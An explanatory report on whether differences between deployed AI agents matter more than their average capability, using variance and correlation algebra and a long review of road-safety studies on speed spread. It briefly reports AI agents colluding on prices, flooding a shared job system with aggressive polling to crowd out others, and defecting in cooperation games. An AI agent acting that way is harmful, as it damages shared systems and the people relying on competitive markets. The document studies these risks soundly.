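# Do differences in behaviour between deployed AI agents create more risk than their average capability?

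## What is the difference between average, spread and correlation?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as buying, trading or editing code, with little human direction. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the basic mechanism as a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts through whatever tools its owner has connected, observes the result and repeats. Two agents form a multi-agent system if one can affect what the other does or knows. Writing to the same file is enough, even if they never exchange messages.

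When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, few were deliberately connecting agents across their business. Agents were more likely to meet by accident. Coding assistants working for different employees can work in the same codebase, scheduling assistants can share a calendar, and consumers' own agents have started using customer-service systems that companies built for humans. Agents also trade in financial markets and compete for shared computing infrastructure. These encounters create interaction risk, the risk of harm from what agents do to one another or together, which testing each agent alone would miss.

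*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures into three types. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. Conflict happens when agents' goals partly differ and they reach an outcome where at least one of them could have done better at nobody's expense. Wars and overfishing are examples. Collusion happens when agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete. The paper gives the example of German petrol stations, where profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two sellers after stations adopted automatic pricing software. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems become more capable, but conflict and collusion could get worse, because they arise from the agents' goals, which more capable agents pursue more effectively.

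One view is that the danger from AI agents comes mainly from how much they differ in speed, caution and policy, and less from their average capability. This argument borrows from the claim that the drivers who crash are those who depart from the speed of surrounding traffic. The opposing view is that agents are too alike, so many make the same mistake at once. The same system can raise both worries. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes an imagined electricity grid run by AI agents, and its list of dangers includes both trading agents that herd together and market chaos among agents of different kinds.

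### Traits and errors

The two views concern different properties of a population, which everyday words like "diverse" and "similar" don't distinguish. The average level is the mean of a trait, such as speed, caution or capability, over all agents in the population. Spread is how much a lasting trait differs from agent to agent, usually measured by the standard deviation, σ, whose square, σ², is the variance. Both describe what the agents are like in general, whereas error correlation, written ρ, is the degree to which their mistakes occur on the same occasions and in the same direction.

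Agents can differ in capability, caution and policy. Capability is how well an agent performs tasks when tested alone. Caution is how sure an agent must be, or how much safety margin it keeps, before it acts. Policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, including the goal its owner gave it. Agents of equal capability can have different policies. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which populations of AI agents played a repeated game that rewards selfishness in the short run, with successful strategies passing to the next generation. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time throughout. Those on OpenAI's GPT-4 began near 70% and declined, and those on Google's Gemini were often below 60%, although the models had started with similar capabilities. Each population ran on a single model, so the experiment compares average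 cooperativeness across populations. It did not test what happens when the models mix, so it does not show that differences between agents are dangerous.

To see how spread and error correlation come apart, take ten agents that pay invoices for ten companies. Each pays when it is sure enough that the invoice is genuine, and "sure enough" ranges from 55% for the boldest agent to 99% for the most cautious. That is a wide spread of caution. All ten, however, consult the same fraud database. For 19 forgeries in 20 the database returns a score near zero and nobody pays. For the twentieth it has a false record and returns 99.9%, and all ten pay. The spread of caution makes no difference, because the bad score clears even the strictest threshold. (A score of 80% would have split them.)

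Now suppose all ten agents have the same threshold of 90%, so the spread is zero, and each makes a separate check that misses one forgery in 20. The average agent is exactly as easy to fool as before. If a forger sends the same invoice to all ten, the average number of agents that pay is about 0.5 in both cases. But the chance that all ten pay is now about one in ten trillion, compared with one in 20 when they shared a database.

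Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, build the same separation into an equation for AI agents that trade an asset. They write each agent's action as

a = λG + r

where G is the gap between the asset's true value and its current price. The coefficient λ measures how hard the agent trades to close that gap, and is a lasting trait. The remainder r is everything else in the agent's behaviour on that occasion, perhaps a reaction to a recent trend or to the tone of the news. Spread is then a matter of how λ differs between agents, and error correlation a matter of whether their r's move together. In the simulated market λ was about 1.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and 1.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Faced with an asset priced 20 dollars too low, the first would buy roughly 30 units and the second 23. The r's are a separate measurement, and in a test of seven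 models Ross and colleagues found them correlated.

In this report, monoculture means a population in which many decisions come from one model or from very similar models. The term is often used as if it meant correlated error, but monoculture is a likely cause of correlated errors. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, applied the term to many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, contrast it with "polyculture", where different decisions come from different algorithms. Hammond and colleagues point out that the cost of training leaves few leading models for agents to run on, so many agents inherit the same flaws. In a harmless example from an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running on the same model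 started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their separate working copies of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

Counting the models in use is a poor substitute for measuring ρ, the correlation between agents' errors. Copies of one model can receive different instructions and information, so they need not err together. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments for this reason. Different models can also share a flaw. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams of coding agents left the same security holes across model families, and the risks persisted when the experimenters mixed models within a team.

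### Harm that depends on one agent's own trait

Whether average, spread or correlation matters most depends on how harm arises, and a little algebra makes this exact. Start with the simplest case, where the harm an agent causes depends only on its own trait x, through some function h(x). Average harm over the population is roughly the harm an average agent would cause, plus half the curvature of h times the variance:

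average harm ≈ h(μ) + ½h″(μ)σ²

Here μ is the mean of the trait, and h″, the second derivative of h, measures how sharply the curve bends. The formula comes from writing each agent's trait as the mean plus a deviation and expanding h around the mean. The term proportional to the deviation averages to zero over the population, because deviations above and below the mean balance. The term proportional to the squared deviation remains, and the average squared deviation is the variance.

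Suppose agents place orders in a market, and the harm each causes equals the square of its order size. If every agent orders 10 units, average harm is 100. If half order 5 and half order 15, the average order is still 10, but average harm is (25 + 225)/2 = 125. The formula gives the same answer, because h″ is 2 and the variance is 25, which makes the correction 25. A wider spread doesn't always increase average harm, though. If harm rose in a straight line with order size, spread would add nothing, and if each extra unit did less damage than the one before, spread would reduce average harm.

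Biologists use this formula to study animals whose temperature varies. Denny (2019) explains in *Performance in a variable world* that an animal that alternates between 21°C and 31°C can have a lower average metabolic rate than one that stays at 26°C, because the curve relating metabolism to temperature bends downward in that range. Mathematicians call this effect Jensen's inequality, and Denny calls ignoring it "the fallacy of the average". He warns that the formula becomes unreliable when the variation is large compared with the width of the curve. The remedy is to calculate h for a large sample of individual values and average the results.

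That warning matters for AI agents because some of the harms people worry about jump sharply at a threshold. Suppose orders of up to 20 units do no damage and any larger order triggers a crash. A population might average 10 units but contain a few agents that order 25. The curve h is flat at the mean, so the formula predicts no harm from spread, yet those few agents cause all the harm. Whether spread matters depends on whether h curves anywhere in the agents' range, not only at the mean.

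### Harm that depends on the gap between two agents

Sometimes no agent's trait is harmful in itself and the trouble comes from a mismatch. Let two agents with traits x and y meet at random, and let harm grow with the square of the gap between them. Then

average of (x − y)² = 2σ²

The expected squared gap between two randomly paired agents is twice the variance and does not depend on the average. Each agent contributes its own variance, and the cross term is zero because random pairing makes the two agents' deviations independent. Suppose half the agents in a large population respond in 5 seconds and half in 15. Half of all random pairs then have no gap and half have a gap of 10 seconds, so the average squared gap is 50, twice the variance of 25. If every agent were 4 seconds faster, the average squared gap would still be 50.

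The result depends on which agents interact. A marketplace that paired fast agents with fast agents and slow with slow would shrink the typical gap without changing the spread of the population. The result also assumes that harm depends on the difference between agents in seconds. If harm depends instead on the ratio, such as one agent being three times as quick as another, then cutting the same number of seconds from every agent's time changes that ratio, so the average matters too.

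Some policies have no meaningful average. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Either rule works if everybody follows it, but there is no sensible midpoint between them. Together, the two trained copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for copies without this extra training. The experiment is small, and because the comparison is with copies that had no extra training, these figures alone cannot separate the effect of the conflicting rules from any effect of the training itself. Still, it is about as clear a case as one could design of harm caused by a difference between agents, and making both agents better at following their own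 rule would not have helped.

### Harm that depends on errors added together

In a market, or in a committee of agents that vote, what counts is often the combined error of everyone. Suppose each of N agents makes errors whose variance over occasions is σₑ², and any two agents' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σₑ²/N + ρσₑ²

The subscript distinguishes σₑ² from the σ² of the earlier formulas. σₑ² measures how much one agent's error fluctuates from occasion to occasion, while σ² measures how much a lasting trait differs between agents. The formula comes from adding up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of agents, and dividing by N². Its first term shrinks as the population grows, because independent errors in opposite directions cancel. The second term, which Ross and colleagues call the floor, remains however many agents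 there are.

Even a modest correlation between agents' errors makes averaging much less effective. With ρ = 0.1, the average error of a hundred agents has 0.109 times the variance of a single agent's error, compared with 0.01 times if the errors were independent. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) expresses this as an effective number of agents, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which is the number of independent agents that would do equally well. A hundred agents are equivalent to about nine independent ones at ρ = 0.1 and just under two at ρ = 0.5, where adding more agents would never raise the effective number above two. The formula is exact when every pair of agents has the same correlation and approximate otherwise.

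*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives a model that helps interpret ρ. With probability ρ, all the agents are right or wrong together, and otherwise each errs independently. In the invoice example, if ρ is 0.3 and each agent misses one forgery in 20, the chance that all ten pay the same forged invoice is 1.5%. That is far closer to the 5% for agents that share a database than to the one in ten trillion for agents whose checks are fully separate.

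The formula has two limits. First, an error that every agent makes every time, such as overpaying by 5%, affects the average but not ρ, because it never varies. Second, a larger variance does damage only if a large joint error is worse than the same errors scattered over time. If each forged invoice costs its victim the same sum regardless of the others, correlated and independent payers lose equal amounts in the long run. Correlation matters when a company or a market can absorb only a limited loss at once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) addresses the possibility that a fleet of agents exceeds an institution's tolerance although each agent looks acceptable on its own.

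### Which form the harm takes

Whether differences between agents create more risk than their average capability depends on the form the harm takes. Even a single incident can be interpreted in more than one way. In another of its experiments, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through, and one run ended with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs.

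If the harm is the total load on the system, only the average polling rate matters for a given number of agents. Half of them polling 10 times a second and half polling 50 times produces the same load as all of them polling 30 times. If the harm is that aggressive agents crowd out patient ones, spread matters, and agents that all poll at the same rate don't have this problem, whatever the rate. If the system can handle the load over a minute but fails when too many requests arrive at the same instant, correlation matters, meaning how closely the agents' bursts coincide. Capability affects each of these harms only indirectly, through its effect on the agents' average polling rate, the differences between them or their timing.

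## Are drivers who differ from the traffic around them in more danger?

The worry about differences between AI agents draws on a claim about traffic, that harm comes from differences in speed between road users rather than from speed itself. If this is right, a slow driver in fast traffic should be in danger too.

The main source of the claim is a US Bureau of Public Roads study, *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (Solomon, 1964), which covered 600 miles of highway in 11 states. Solomon took the pre-crash speeds of nearly 10,000 drivers from estimates in accident reports, and used concealed instruments to record the speeds of 290,000 drivers on the same roads. Most crashes happen at the speeds most people drive, whether or not those speeds are dangerous, so he divided the number of vehicles in crashes at each speed by the miles that all traffic drove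 at that speed.

| Speed (mph) | Share of daytime miles | Vehicles in crashes per 100 million miles, day | The same, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 or less | 0.1% | 43,238 | 23,769 |
| 33–37 | 2.3% | 550 | 1,119 |
| 48–52 | 25.7% | 127 | 250 |
| 63–72 | 11.1% | 84 | 295 |
| 73 or more | 1.4% | 139 | 977 |

At night, crash rates were high for both slow and fast drivers and lower in between. By day, they were very high for slow drivers but rose only slightly at high speeds. Daytime drivers at 73 mph or more crashed about as often per mile as those near 50 mph, which was close to the average speed of 52 mph (84 km/h). When Solomon compared drivers with the average on their own stretch of road, the crash rate was usually lowest 5 to 10 mph above that average and rose on both sides. Slow drivers had the highest rate in every age group and for both sexes, so the pattern wasn't simply due to elderly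 people driving slowly. In about a third of rear-end collisions between two cars, the drivers' speeds had differed by 30 mph or more, compared with 1% of pairs of cars in normal traffic.

Cirillo (1968), in *Interstate system accident research*, extended the finding to interstates, which have no driveways or crossroads, using data from twenty state highway departments. Risk again rose on either side of the average speed. The Federal Highway Administration's *Synthesis of Safety Research Related to Speed and Speed Management* (1998) reports that Cirillo used about 2,000 vehicles and counted only daytime crashes between vehicles going the same way. These data suit a study of collisions between fast and slow cars, but they leave out drivers who run off the road alone, so we can't use them to estimate how much of the total danger comes from differences in speed.

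Fast drivers are a poor test of the claim in any case. A car doing 80 mph in 60 mph traffic is unusual, but it is also fast, and its driver has less time to react and needs more road to stop however anyone else drives. A car doing 40 is unusual without being fast. If differing is dangerous in itself, slow drivers should crash more, so the left side of the U is the part that matters. (Crashing more often is also not quite the same as being in more danger. Solomon counted 31 injured people per 100 crashed vehicles at 40 mph and 70 at 65 mph.)

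### How often drivers meet

Hauer hypothesised in *Accidents, overtaking and speed control* (1971) that crashes are related to overtaking, and that drivers at unusual speeds overtake, or get overtaken, more often.

Take a driver at speed v, and let u stand for the speed of another car going the same way. If that car is ahead and slower, the gap closes at v − u miles per hour, so in an hour the driver catches every car of that speed that started within v − u miles. If the other car is behind and faster, the gap closes at u − v, and the same reasoning gives the number of cars that come past. Adding up both kinds of encounter over all the other cars gives

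encounters per hour = k × average of |v − u|

where k is the number of cars on each mile of road and the bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign.

Now suppose the driver speeds up by 1 mph. The driver then has one more encounter per hour for every slower car on a mile of road, and one fewer for every faster car. Speeding up therefore reduces encounters while most of the traffic is faster, and increases them once most of it is slower. The driver has the fewest encounters at the median speed, which half the traffic exceeds.

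For example, suppose each mile of road holds five cars, one each at 30, 50, 55, 60 and 65 mph. In an hour, a driver at the median speed of 55 mph overtakes 30 cars (25 travelling at 30 mph and 5 at 50 mph) and is overtaken by 15, which makes 45 encounters. A driver at the mean speed of 52 mph has 48. A driver at 35 mph has 95, nearly all with cars coming from behind, and a driver at 75 mph has 115, all with cars the driver overtakes. If everyone drove 10 mph faster, these numbers would stay the same, so in this model the average speed doesn't affect the number of encounters per hour.

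But Solomon's rates are per mile, and a slow driver spends longer on each mile. Per mile, the driver in the example has 2.7 encounters at 35 mph, 0.8 at 55 and 1.5 at 75. That makes the low-speed side of the curve steeper than the high-speed side, as in Solomon's data, but not nearly as steep as Solomon's. At 20 mph the driver would have 8 encounters per mile, about ten times as many as at 55. Solomon's daytime crash rate at 22 mph and below was more than 300 times the rate at 53 to 57 mph. A different mix of traffic would change the factor of ten somewhat, but overtaking seems unlikely to explain a factor of 300.

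The safest speed was 5 to 10 mph above the average, which also fits poorly with the idea that drivers are safest when they match the traffic around them. Shinar, in *Speed and Crashes*, suggests that a tail of slow vehicles may pull the average below the median, so the safest speed could still lie near the median. But across all of Solomon's roads, the median daytime speed, weighted by miles driven, was about 52 mph, the same as the average, so the safest speed was above both.

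Hauer's formula counts encounters between vehicles and treats each as equally risky. He developed it for two-lane rural roads between intersections, and it does not cover crashes in which a single vehicle runs off the road. According to the Federal Highway Administration, fewer than a third of US crashes in 1996, and only 5% of fatal ones, involved two or more vehicles travelling in the same direction. Including head-on crashes during overtaking would raise those shares, but the formula would still account for only some crashes.

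### Bad estimates and turning cars

Solomon took the speeds of crashed vehicles from drivers, police and witnesses. About 21% of the reports gave no speed, so he assigned speeds to those vehicles based on their other characteristics. White and Nelson showed mathematically in 1970 that errors in the speeds of crashed vehicles can produce a U-shaped curve by themselves. The Research Triangle Institute's *Speed and Accidents Volume II* (1970) summarises their result as showing that such errors make the crash rate look too high far from the average speed and too low near it.

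Because most drivers travel near the average speed, a few errors in accident reports can make very slow and very fast driving look much more dangerous than they are. Suppose that all drivers are equally likely to crash, and that one in 100 drives very slowly, one in 100 very fast and the rest near the average. Of 1,000 crashed drivers, 10 were very slow, 10 very fast and 980 near the average. Now suppose the accident reports wrongly record 20 of the 980 as very slow and 20 as very fast. Both extreme groups grow from 10 to 30, while the traffic survey still shows one driver in 100 at each extreme, so very slow and very fast driving both look about three times as dangerous as they are. Shinar also suspects a bias, since drivers who have just crashed have a reason to understate their speed, which would make fast drivers appear slower than they were.

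Errors in the speed estimates alone can't explain the high crash rate at the slow end of Solomon's curve, though. Vehicles going 22 mph or less drove 0.1% of the daytime miles but made up 20% of the vehicles in daytime crashes. If that were all error, about one in five crashed vehicles would have been wrongly recorded as going that slowly. Most of these vehicles must really have been going slowly.

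The drivers who crashed at low speeds may have been in places where everyone was going slowly. Solomon measured traffic at one spot that state engineers had chosen as typical of each stretch of highway, and avoided places where something forced drivers to slow down. But the stretches averaged 17 miles, and crashes could happen anywhere along them. A car that crashed at 35 mph on a bend everybody takes at 35 would count as far below the average. The dates didn't match either, because the speeds came from 1957 and 1958 and the crashes from three or four years ending in June 1958. Solomon adjusted for changes in traffic and got similar results from a single year's data, which reasonably addresses the mismatch in dates but not the difference in location.

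A more serious problem is that many slow cars were about to turn. A driver waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic is at risk because of the turn. If somebody hits the car, it enters the accident records as a very slow vehicle, but the speed surveys contain few cars like it. Solomon conceded that up to half of the crashes at 10 to 30 mph might have happened at intersections, but argued that removing them would hardly change the curve. Halving a rate of 43,238 still leaves a very high rate, but "half" was a guess because his data did not identify the intersection crashes.

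The Research Triangle Institute tried to collect better data on the state roads of Monroe County, Indiana. Trained investigators went to the scenes of crashes, radar teams measured traffic at the same places under similar conditions, and sensors in the surface of one highway recorded passing vehicles around the clock. The institute's report, *Speed and Accidents Volume I* (1970), covers 200 crashes, 44% of which involved a turn. Excluding those crashes, the number of vehicles in crashes per million miles was 0.8 for drivers within about 5 mph of the average speed and for those 5 to 15 mph slower. It was 1.3 for those 5 to 15 mph faster, and 9.8 for those more than about 15 mph from the average in either direction.

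West and Dunn published these results in 1971. *Effects of Speed*, the National Academies' review of research up to the late 1990s, reports that the raised crash rates at low speeds disappeared, which goes further than the institute's figures support. The curve became flat for drivers moderately below the average speed, but those more than 15 mph below it still crashed about ten times as often per mile as drivers near it.

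It is hard to judge how seriously to take the two ends. Each contains 24 vehicles. If risk were the same at all speeds, each would contain about three, so errors would have had to misplace roughly 40 of the 154 vehicles, a large share, to create the whole excess. But the sensors could identify the crashed vehicle, or the group of cars it was travelling in, with high confidence only about a quarter of the time, and the institute could not estimate the errors in its speeds for crashed vehicles. Leaving out turns also doesn't remove every car that had a good reason to be slow. One car in the accident records, with an estimated speed of zero, was hit from behind while stopping for a flagman.

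Two other studies also found the U-shaped pattern, at least for some drivers. Harkey and colleagues (1990) found it on roads in Colorado and North Carolina even after leaving out intersection crashes, but they relied on police estimates of speed, so White and Nelson's objection applies in full. In Britain, Munden (1967) compared drivers with the four cars ahead of them and the four behind. Drivers he observed only once showed no U, while those he observed more than once did. Munden inferred that the people in danger are those who habitually drive at unusual speeds. That would tie the danger to a lasting trait of the driver, which is the kind of difference that spread measures. Shinar suggests instead that regular users of a road may have been turning off it or joining it as part of their usual trip.

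Cowley sorted Solomon's data by type of crash in 1980, and according to the National Academies, the full U appeared for only one type, head-on collisions at night. Overtaking on a two-lane road in the dark could well cause such collisions, which gives Hauer's idea some support. But head-on crashes and sideswipes between oncoming vehicles together made up less than 20% of crashes at every speed, too few to account for the shape of the overall curve.

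### Comparing crashed cars with similar cars

Fildes and colleagues (1991) measured drivers' speeds unobtrusively on two urban and two rural roads in Australia, then stopped the drivers and asked about crashes they had been in. This avoided having to estimate speeds before a crash. Reported crashes rose steadily with speed. Drivers below the average speed reported the fewest, so driving at the average had no advantage. However, the samples were small, and nobody had recorded how fast the drivers were going when they crashed. The researchers also saw none of the very slow vehicles that dominate the low-speed end of Solomon's curve, so their finding about slower drivers applies only to those a little below the average.

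The best-designed study of the group comes from Adelaide, where Kloeden and colleagues (1997) compared cars that had crashed with similar cars that had not. They studied more than 150 cars in crashes that sent at least one person away by ambulance, and worked out the cars' speeds by reconstructing each crash. The comparison cars were travelling freely in the same direction at the same place, time of day and day of the week. A car that crashed on a bend that everybody takes at 35 was therefore compared with other cars taking that bend. The speed limit was 60 km/h (37 mph), which was also roughly the average speed.

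Above 60 km/h, the risk of being in such a crash about doubled with each additional 5 km/h. By that rule, a driver's risk is four times as high at 70 as at 60, and sixteen times as high at 80. Below 60, the risk did not differ statistically from the risk at 60. Nearly 25% of the crashed cars had been going faster than 72 km/h, compared with 2% of free-flowing traffic.

The study's evidence is weakest for slow drivers, which is where the claim needs testing. It counts only crashes with injuries, and slow crashes injure fewer people. It also leaves out cars that were slowing down, some of which may have caused a crash. Errors in the reconstructed speeds are less likely to explain why the curve doesn't rise for slow drivers, because White and Nelson's result implies that such errors would raise both ends. The errors may have made the curve look steeper for fast drivers than it is.

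Studies of this kind also can't detect the danger a slow driver creates for other people. If a car pulls out to pass a tractor and hits an oncoming van, the tractor driver isn't in the crash and doesn't count as a case. This is one reason researchers also compare whole roads with one another.

SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, now concludes that drivers who go faster than the average on their road have a higher risk, and that slower drivers have neither a higher nor a lower risk. It attributes the U-shaped curve in older studies to cars manoeuvring at low speed, and notes that more recent studies which exclude these cars find extra risk only for faster drivers. SWOV's conclusion about slower drivers is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. Kloeden and colleagues failed to detect extra risk, which doesn't rule out a small one, and the Indiana figures don't settle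 the question for drivers who are far slower than the rest. But a driver going 5 km/h below the average differs from the traffic as much as one going 5 km/h above it, and only the faster driver has been shown to be in more danger.

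## Are roads with a wider spread of speeds more dangerous?

A road where speeds vary widely may have more crashes than one where everyone drives at about the same speed, even if slow drivers are in no extra danger themselves. People usually apply this claim about roads, rather than claims about individual drivers, to populations of AI agents. Its best-known source is the economist Charles Lave.

Lave published *Speeding, Coordination, and the 55 mph Limit* in 1985, when federal law still held American drivers to 55 mph. He compared fatality rates across 48 states, separately for six types of road: interstates, arterials (main through roads) and collectors (smaller roads that feed them), each in rural and urban versions. For each type he recorded the average speed and the spread. He measured spread as the gap between the average and the 85th-percentile speed, which 85% of drivers don't exceed.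 He also allowed for the number of traffic citations per driver and for access to medical care. The National Academies report these results:

| Road type | Was a wider spread linked to more deaths? | Variation in fatality rates that the whole model explained |
|---|---|---|
| Rural interstates | Yes | 62% in 1981, 52% in 1982 |
| Rural arterials | In one year of data only | A quarter or less |
| Urban arterials | In one year of two | 17–18% |
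| Urban interstates, rural and urban collectors | No | A quarter or less |

Once Lave had controlled for the spread of speeds, average speed was not significantly related to deaths on any type of road. He later wrote in Access Magazine, when Congress was about to let states set their own speed limits, that "variance kills, not speed." Like Hauer, he blamed overtaking, and he concluded that a good speed limit is one that people will obey.

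The results are much weaker than the slogan. Only the rural interstate model explained much of the difference between states. The "not speed" half is based on a failure to detect an effect of average speed while every state had the same 55 mph limit. That limit probably kept average speeds similar across states, which would make their effect hard to detect.

Another problem is that Lave's measure of spread mostly captures how far the fast drivers exceed the average. If two states have the same average speed, the one with the higher 85th percentile has more very fast drivers. We would expect more deaths there even if the danger came only from high speeds and not from the spread.

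Responses followed in 1989 and 1990 from Levy and Asch, Fowles and Loeb, Rodriguez, Lave himself, and Snyder, whose paper was *Speeding, Coordination, and the 55-MPH Limit* (1989). Many added variables such as drivers' ages and alcohol use. According to the National Academies, these analyses confirmed that the spread of speeds mattered but found that average speed mattered too. The "not speed" half of the slogan therefore lost much of its support within about five years.

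### Road design as a confound

Garber and Gadiraju (1988) compared stretches of road in Virginia instead of whole states. The roads ranged from interstates to rural collectors, all with average speeds of at least 45 mph. Across all the roads, those with faster traffic had fewer crashes, because the fastest roads were mostly interstates, which are built to a higher standard. Within each type of road, there was no link between average speed and crashes.

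Within each type of road, crash rates still rose with the variance of speeds. But road design could explain this too. Kloeden and colleagues pointed out that well-designed roads give drivers room to overtake and to wait for a turn, so fewer queues form behind slow vehicles. The same features prevent crashes. A road without these features will have more varied speeds and more crashes, even if the variation itself does no harm.

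Comparing roads of the same type removes some of this confound, but two rural arterials can still differ widely in bends, driveways and turning lanes. Garber and Gadiraju's model for rural arterials used only the spread of speeds to predict the crash rate. The National Academies note that Lave and the people who responded to him also left out differences in design and traffic levels within each type of road.

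Baruya and Finch (1994) found that the average and the spread pulled in opposite directions on British urban roads. Faster roads had a narrower spread relative to their average speed, which went with fewer crashes, but the higher average went with more. On balance the faster roads had more injury crashes. (Their speed data came from 1992 and 1993 and their crash data from 1983 to 1988, so the match is rough.)

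### Drivers who don't affect one another

Even if roads of identical design had more crashes where speeds varied more, this would not show that drivers are in danger because their speed differs from that of the traffic around them. Gary Davis, an engineer at the University of Minnesota, argued this in *Is the Claim that "Variance Kills" an Ecological Fallacy?* (2002). An ecological fallacy is an inference about individuals' risk from a pattern seen only between groups.

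Suppose each driver's risk depends only on that driver's own speed and doubles with every extra 5 km/h, the rate Kloeden and colleagues found above 60 km/h in Adelaide. A driver at 50 km/h then has a quarter of the risk of a driver at 60, and a driver at 70 has four times the risk. If half the drivers go at 50 and half at 70, the average speed is still 60, but the average risk is 2.125 times what it would be if everyone drove at 60, because the fast drivers add far more risk than the slow drivers take away.

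On a real road, most speeds cluster around the average. If they follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

average risk = r(μ) × exp(k²σ²/2)

where r(μ) is the risk of a driver at the mean speed, and k is ln 2 divided by 5, or about 0.139, which makes risk double every 5 km/h. With a standard deviation of 5 km/h, the exponential factor is 1.27. With 10 km/h it is 2.61. Widening the spread from 5 to 10 therefore about doubles the road's crash rate, although the average speed hasn't changed and nobody is in any danger from anybody else's speed. Keeping the spread at 5 and making every driver go 5.2 km/h faster would have the same effect.

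The Adelaide results don't support the assumption that risk keeps falling below 60 km/h, but average risk still about doubles without it. If risk stays at 1 for everyone below 60 km/h and doubles with every 5 km/h above that, the average rises from 1.46 to 2.90.

The steepness of the curve, k, matters more because it is squared. Kloeden and colleagues later estimated that driving 10 km/h above the average on rural roads doubles a driver's risk (reported in Kockelman and Ma, 2007, *Freeway Speeds and Speed Variations Preceding Crashes, Within and Across Lanes*). If risk doubles every 10 km/h instead of every 5, the same widening of the spread raises the crash rate by only about 20%.

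Crash totals for each road don't show which drivers were at risk. Suppose risk doubled with every 5 km/h a driver slowed down. Widening the spread of speeds would then raise the crash rate by exactly the same factor as if risk doubled with every 5 km/h a driver sped up. The crash rate would also rise with spread if risk followed a U-shaped curve like Solomon's. These three accounts of who is in danger are incompatible, but they all predict Lave's finding, so it can't be evidence for one over the others.

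This matters for anyone who wants to reduce the spread. Take the road with half its drivers at 50 km/h and half at 70, where risk depends only on a driver's own speed:

| Change | Average speed (km/h) | Standard deviation (km/h) | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10 | 2.125 |
| Slow drivers speed up to 60 | 65 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Fast drivers slow down to 60 | 55 | 5 | 0.625 |
| Both groups move 5 km/h towards 60 | 60 | 5 | 1.25 |

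All three changes halve the spread of speeds, but one of them makes the road more dangerous. Someone who has read that variance in speed kills might well recommend that change.

Davis's argument does not refute the prediction about totals. Forecasting crashes on this imaginary road still requires knowing the spread as well as the average, and narrowing the spread around the same average would prevent crashes. A wider spread also concentrates the risk among fewer drivers. With the bell-shaped distribution, the fastest 8% of drivers account for half the risk when the standard deviation is 10 km/h, compared with the fastest 24% when it is 5 km/h.

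The argument also doesn't rule out that drivers sometimes endanger one another. If overtaking causes crashes, as Hauer proposed, roads with a wider spread of speeds will have more crashes for that reason too.

Totals can hide an effect as easily as they can suggest one. Davis (2006), in *A Case Control Study of Speed and Crash Risk*, simulated pedestrians running into the road on 25 residential streets, using measurements of the real traffic there. A simulated driver avoids a collision by passing before the pedestrian arrives or by stopping in time. The distance needed to stop is

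v × t + v²/2a

where v is the car's speed, t the driver's reaction time and a the braking rate. With a reaction time of one second and braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 20 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 28 metres from 50 km/h. Speed clearly matters in an encounter of this kind.

But when Davis compared whole streets, the average speed of the traffic hardly helped to predict the chance of a collision. Its estimated effect was about a third of its standard error, while the effect of traffic volume was six times its standard error. A researcher with only the street averages might have concluded that speed was irrelevant to pedestrians' safety. This also counts against Lave's other finding, that average speed had no effect, because he compared states, which are a much coarser unit than streets.

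### Traffic just before a crash

Researchers can avoid the problem with totals by looking at what traffic was doing when crashes happened. Kockelman and Ma did this for the 55 crashes that killed or injured someone on six freeways in Orange County, California, in January 1998. They used traffic counts from sensors in the road up to 2,000 feet upstream, covering every 30 seconds of the half hour before each crash. They then tested whether speeds, or differences in speed, could predict a crash within the next three, five or ten minutes.

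The models did little better than one that ignored traffic conditions, and neither speed nor its variation rose or fell before a crash.

This is weak evidence against the claim, mostly for reasons Kockelman and Ma give themselves. The recorded time of a crash could be wrong by five minutes or more, which is a serious problem because the test concerns crashes in the next three minutes. The sensors also didn't measure the speed of individual cars, so Kockelman and Ma estimated average speeds from how long vehicles covered the sensor. They then inferred the differences between cars from changes in those averages, which they call "a bold assumption".

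The study also used only observations from the half hour before a crash, so it could only detect a change within that half hour. If varied speeds had made the road dangerous for the whole 30 minutes, the study would not have detected the effect.

Other researchers who used sensor data did find a link. The Institute for Transportation's *Evaluation of Speed Limit Policy Impacts on Iowa Highways* (2019) cites two such studies. Oh and colleagues (2005) found that the standard deviation of speed was the best predictor of a crash, and Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2004) found that crashes were more likely when speeds varied downstream and traffic was dense upstream. The second finding sounds like fast traffic running into the back of a queue, which can happen even if every driver would choose the same speed on an empty road.

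Golob and colleagues studied a year of crashes on the same Orange County freeways and found both the highest and the lowest crash rates in traffic with little variation in speed. According to Kockelman and Ma, the morning rate was 6.3 crashes per million vehicle miles in heavy congestion, when everyone was slow, and 0.6 when traffic was fast and the road was nearly full. A difference in the spread of speeds, at least as Golob and colleagues measured it, can't have caused this tenfold difference in crash rates.

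### Variation from minute to minute

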